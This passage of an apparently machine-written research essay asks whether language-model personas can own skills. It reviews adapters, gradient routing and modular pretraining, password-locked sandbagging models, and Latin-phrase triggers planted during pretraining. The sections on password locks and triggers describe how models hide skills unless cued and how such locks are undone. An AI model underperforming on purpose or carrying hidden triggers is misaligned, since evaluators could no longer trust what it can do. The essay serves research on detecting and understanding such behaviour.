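This matters for the argument from reinforcement learning, which shows at most that a skill could be tied to the Assistant's turns, where any character the model plays may also be able to use it. A character in a story outside the chat format would be a stricter test, especially since Danilov and colleagues found that the Assistant shares far fewer distinctive features with story characters than with role-play characters.

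After fine-tuning makes the Assistant malicious, it still speaks in the Assistant's turns, so it would keep any skill that depends on the turn markers. It might lose skills that depend on features for being an assistant, because Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training weakens these features. Wang and colleagues give some reason to expect its knowledge to survive. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more illegal actions but not to make more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. To test whether skills also survive, a researcher could misalign a reasoning model and compare its scores on hard coding problems before and after.

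## Rare triggers, adapters and training that isolates a capability

Post-training might tie a skill to the Assistant by accident, but it is hard to tell whether this has happened. Researchers can tie a skill to chosen weights on purpose. The more they have to change ordinary training to do this, the less likely it seems that a persona would acquire its own circuit under ordinary training.

### What a rare persona is worth to training

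Training tends to build a private circuit for a persona only if the circuit lowers the average prediction error. If the persona fills a fraction *f* of the text, and the circuit lowers the error on that persona's tokens by Δ, then:

*average gain per token = f × Δ*

If Δ is 0.1 (an invented value) and pirates speak one in a million tokens of the pretraining text, the average gain is 0.0000001. If a developer fine-tunes the model on nothing but pirate dialogue, *f* is close to 1 and the gain is about 0.1, a million times larger. In pretraining, a circuit that lowered the error by 0.001 on 1% of the text would produce an average gain 100 times larger than the pirate circuit's, and it might need no more parameters.

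Rarity makes a private circuit less worthwhile overall. It reduces interference, because the pirate's circuit would seldom be active at the same time as the circuits it overlaps with. But it reduces the circuit's benefit by the same factor, and the circuit still needs the same number of parameters.

Rarity also weakens the training signal. In a batch of 4 million tokens, about four would come from the pirate, and those would rarely include a sum. An adding circuit has several parts that must work together, so having only some of them may not lower the error at all. A memorised response, such as a catchphrase, needs only a link from a cue to a reply.

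The absolute amount of rare text matters as well as its fraction, since one millionth of a 10-trillion-token dataset is still 10 million tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. Rare text can therefore teach a model a simple habit, but it is much less likely to teach a complex skill that only one persona has.

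Targeted fine-tuning has the opposite problem. The signal is strong, but if every example comes from the pirate, nothing in the training stops what the model learns from affecting other personas. Adjusting the shared adder lowers the error as well as building a new one would, so something else has to enforce the separation.

### An adapter for one persona

The simplest way to enforce separation is to freeze the model and train an adapter that the software loads only when the pirate speaks. The adapter changes a frozen weight matrix *W* to *W + BA*, where *A* and *B* are much smaller matrices that training adjusts. *Small Is Enough* (2026) uses this method to train one adapter per user, which rewrites AI-edited text in that user's style.

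An adapter can hold information that the frozen model it is attached to lacks. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested this with sequences of 64 symbols, drawn at random from a set of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and nothing the frozen model knows helps predict them. An adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, stored up to 86% of the bits in 1,600 sequences, or about 970,000 bits.

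Adapters trained to create a persona seem to hold something different. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a malicious one, on three open models. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona and had a larger model answer questions in character. They trained the smaller models to prefer those answers to their own, then trained them on 12,000 transcripts of the models describing themselves or talking to copies of themselves.

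Maiya and colleagues describe the result as a change of "manner over content". For example, when a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B all declined, each in its own voice. Scores on common benchmarks barely changed, most likely because these personas still use the frozen model's circuits for maths and general knowledge.

Even when an adapter improves a skill, nearly all of that skill can come from the original model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 13 trainable numbers (26 bytes), which control how it recombines directions that are already prominent in the frozen weights. After reinforcement learning on hard maths problems, the model's average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to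 55.2%, so training only the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full training.

Twenty-six bytes are too few to contain a method for solving equations, so most of the skill must have been in the frozen weights already. The paper's main result is a score of 91% on a set of school maths problems, but the benefit of training is harder to judge because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. When Morris and colleagues trained on worked solutions instead, they needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use its existing mechanisms, while imitation adds more.

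If an adapter does contain a new skill, unloading it removes the skill from one persona and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. But this separation depends on the software that loads the adapter, and another persona might use the skill if it spoke while the adapter was loaded. For instance, an arithmetic adapter for Llama-7B also made the model better at answering questions about objects in boxes.

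### Confining a skill to chosen weights

Another approach separates the skill during training. Normally, any training example can change any weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let certain examples change only the weights reserved for them, though the whole network still takes part in making each prediction.

In their largest language experiment, they trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and confined what it learned from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "antibodies" and "influenza", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Then they ablated those neurons, trained the model for 32 steps on general text to repair the damage, and retrained it briefly on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge came back.

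| Test text | Rise in error after ablation | Rise in error after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, not counting the 20 chosen tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Ablation can make a largely private component look shared. Removing these neurons hurt performance on general text even more than on virology, apparently because the rest of the network had come to depend on them. After the repair and retraining, the remaining damage was more than five times as large for virology as for general text. A test of persona ownership should therefore include a short period of repair that doesn't involve the skill in question.

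*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a refinement called *selective gradient masking*, which avoids much of this dependence. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.

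Zeroing the reserved weights after training removed much of the model's knowledge of biology. It also reduced general knowledge by about as much as training with 5% less compute would. To find out whether the biology knowledge was gone or only hidden, Shilov and colleagues retrained the model on biology until it matched an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, as many as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or neighbouring subjects. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard "unlearning" procedure recovered in only 50 steps. The slower recovery after zeroing is good evidence that the reserved weights held the knowledge.

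To predict biology text, though, the reserved weights also relied on shared layers, which had already processed the grammar and the ordinary words. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a specialist module relies on shared layers. The researchers added small removable modules to each MLP block and trained each module on one subject, while a large core learned from everything else and partly from the specialist text.

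In a test with children's stories, researchers switched off the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training, so much of what a model needs for a specialist story is evidently general knowledge of language and stories. On the same measure, specialist topics averaged 95% with the right module switched on. General stories scored 94%, so other skills again suffered little.

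Larger models seem to keep a greater share of what they learn in specialist modules. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, trained on subjects such as virology and nuclear physics, removing a module did relatively more damage in the larger ones. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, while large ones also learn a lot that is specific to a subject. In their comparison, an earlier design with no shared core did poorly when a subject had little text, because each module had to relearn basic language from its own small share. A persona that is rare in the training text would have the same difficulty if its circuits were completely separate.

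All these experiments divide the text by subject or language, not by speaker. To give a pirate persona its own addition circuit, a developer would have to let the pirate's sums update only the pirate's weights, and switch those weights off whenever another persona did a sum. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later instruction tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation in their models.

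### Why nearby skills end up in the same place

Gradient routing has a side effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. In another model, they confined what it learned from the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The model also came to use that dimension for words they had not confined to it, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They propose that once a useful component exists, the model uses it for related text too, which reduces the error on that text and makes training less likely to build the same component elsewhere.

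Shilov and colleagues measured how strong this effect can be. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with some weights reserved for Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled so that it could update any weight. The unlabelled text contained 144 million tokens, but the unreserved weights learned only as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The reserved weights absorbed nearly all the rest. In tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the unreserved weights of the larger models.

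In ordinary training, absorption should favour shared circuits. The model probably learns a general addition circuit long before it has seen many pirates do arithmetic, and that circuit would handle the pirate's sums too. A persona-owned circuit is more plausible if a skill first appears in that persona's training text, but later personas might then use the same circuit.

### Skills behind a password

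A model can also have a skill that it shows only when given a particular cue. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The resulting behavior looks like that of two personas, only one of which can program. The password might activate a separate programming circuit or release one that the model already uses.

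*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden skill and a missing one can produce exactly the same failures, so the model's answers alone can't show whether a skill is hidden or missing. Retraining is more informative, since a hidden skill should come back quickly.

Greenblatt and colleagues therefore retrained the locked models on correct answers without the password. For coding and maths, a single example was often enough to restore most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information. One example can't teach a model to program, so the retraining must have restored access to a skill the model already had.

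Retraining on one subject usually restored others too. A model locked on both code and maths recovered on both after examples from only one, even when the two had different passwords. This is easier to explain if the model had learned something like "answer badly unless there is a password", which a few good answers can undo, than if each password activated its own set of circuits.

These models had their skills before the researchers locked them, and a persona that acquires a skill during training might store it differently. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models that were locked from the start as they learned to apply chains of simple functions. Without the password, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as for models locked after learning the functions, but the number was still small. A skill learned only with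 a cue present may be somewhat harder to unlock but still not exclusive to that cue.

Measurements inside locked models also suggest that the skill remains intact. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied open models that answered science questions wrongly under certain conditions. In 28 of 33 runs, correcting the activations along one direction at one layer restored most of the missing accuracy. This didn't work for another type of lock, which extra training had spread across many layers, but those models still answered correctly when they saw the password, so they had kept the skill too.

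### A Latin phrase that switches to French

Developers usually add password locks to a finished model. The Gaperon models are closer to a rare persona because their developers planted the cues during pretraining. When a certain three-word Latin phrase appears in English text, the model continues in French. Another phrase switches it to German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the ten attention heads that contributed most to each switch with the ten that mattered most when the text was already in French or German. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the Jaccard overlap was between 0.18 and 0.43, meaning that three to six of the ten heads were the same. The overlap expected by chance is less than 0.01. Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at German whether or not the Latin phrase was present. For French,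 ablation had no clear effect in the two larger models, possibly because their training data contained so much French that it was almost a default.

The trigger does have some components of its own. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 8-billion-parameter model, attention heads in early layers detect the Latin words and pass on a signal. In much of the middle of the network, a probe trained to recognise French does not detect this signal, although disrupting it stops the switch to French. The MLP block in the last layer then turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect. The paper concludes that this block handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

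The results for the German trigger were unclear. German made up less than 1% of the training text, and the researchers suspect the model's German was too weak for the trigger to work. If so, the trigger depends on a language skill that the model has to learn from other text.

This is roughly what the rarity calculation predicts. The model learned a simple detector and signal specific to the rare phrase, but reused its existing, complex ability to write French. A pirate persona could likewise have its own features for recognising a request for a pirate and carrying that information through the network, but use the same addition circuit as other personas. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether triggers for harmful behaviour also reuse existing circuits.

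### How close ordinary training comes

By the ablation definition, a persona has its own circuit if an adapter adds a skill the frozen model lacks and the software loads that adapter only for that persona. Reserved weights could do the same if developers divided the training text by speaker. Passwords and triggers mostly produce persona-specific control, because only the switch is private. None of these studies shows stronger ownership, where other personas couldn't use the circuit even while it was running.

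Ordinary post-training most resembles the password experiments, because a marker for the Assistant's turn comes before every reply, much as the password comes before every good answer. But researchers also trained the locked models to answer badly without the password, whereas developers don't usually train other personas to do tasks badly. Any barrier between the Assistant's skills and other personas should therefore be weaker than a password lock, at least for skills the model had before post-training. Skills it learns only in the Assistant's turns are more like those of the models locked from the start, which took more examples to unlock.

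Mixture-of-experts models are the closest ordinary equivalent of gradient routing. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) explains that if a model sends different languages to different experts, text in each language mostly updates that language's experts. Experts that the text doesn't use neither run nor learn from it, so the model comes close to following both of Shilov and colleagues' rules without anyone labelling the text. However, the argument treats the attention layers and other shared parts as frozen, and ordinary training changes those too.

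A model is also less likely to use different experts for two English-speaking personas than for two languages, especially when the sum is written in the same digits. A researcher could check this by giving the pirate and the Assistant identical sums and recording which experts are active at each digit. If the experts differed, switching off those used only for the pirate would test whether they compute the sum or only phrase the answer like a pirate.
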